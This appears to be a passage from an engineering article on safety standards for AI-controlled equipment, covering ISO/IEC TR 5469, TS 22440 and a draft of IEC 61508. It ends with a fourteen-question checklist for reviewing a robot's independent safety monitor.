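Guidance specific to AI is newer. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function and a conventional safety function that protects AI-controlled equipment. The robot's monitor is the second kind. A successor, TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the first part of TS 22440 as a project, and ISO/IEC reports that the comment period for a draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) covers safety and AI for road vehicles.

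The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 refers to three classes of AI software. Engineers can assess class I with existing safety standards, but class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. The draft applies to class I, and to class II when used with TS 22440. A large neural network may well belong to class III, which is a good reason to keep learned parts out of the monitor.

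### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should ask to see a log, recording or calculation behind each answer.

1. Can the monitor stop the plant when the controller's computer is off?
2. Do the monitor's key measurements reach it without passing through that computer?
3. Do the time stamps give the moment of sampling, and what does the monitor do when the clocks may be wrong?
4. How old can a reading be before the monitor stops the plant?
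5. Which entries in the delay budget has someone measured under the worst conditions?
6. How many false alarms per hour did the monitor raise on recordings that nobody used to set its thresholds?
7. Who chose the faults, and which known failures did the team leave out?
8. Can the testers set the delay, message loss and clock offset, and repeat a failed test exactly?
9. How many independent trials did the team run, how many faults did the monitor miss, and what upper bound follows?
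10. What were the longest detection delay and the smallest safety margin, and when did they occur?
11. Does the plant reach a safe state when someone disconnects or freezes the monitor?
12. Did the team test the complete stop on real hardware, with the heaviest load and the worst floor?
13. Did the team measure coverage with the current version of the controller?
14. Which changes require new tests, and who can stop the plant from running until they are complete?
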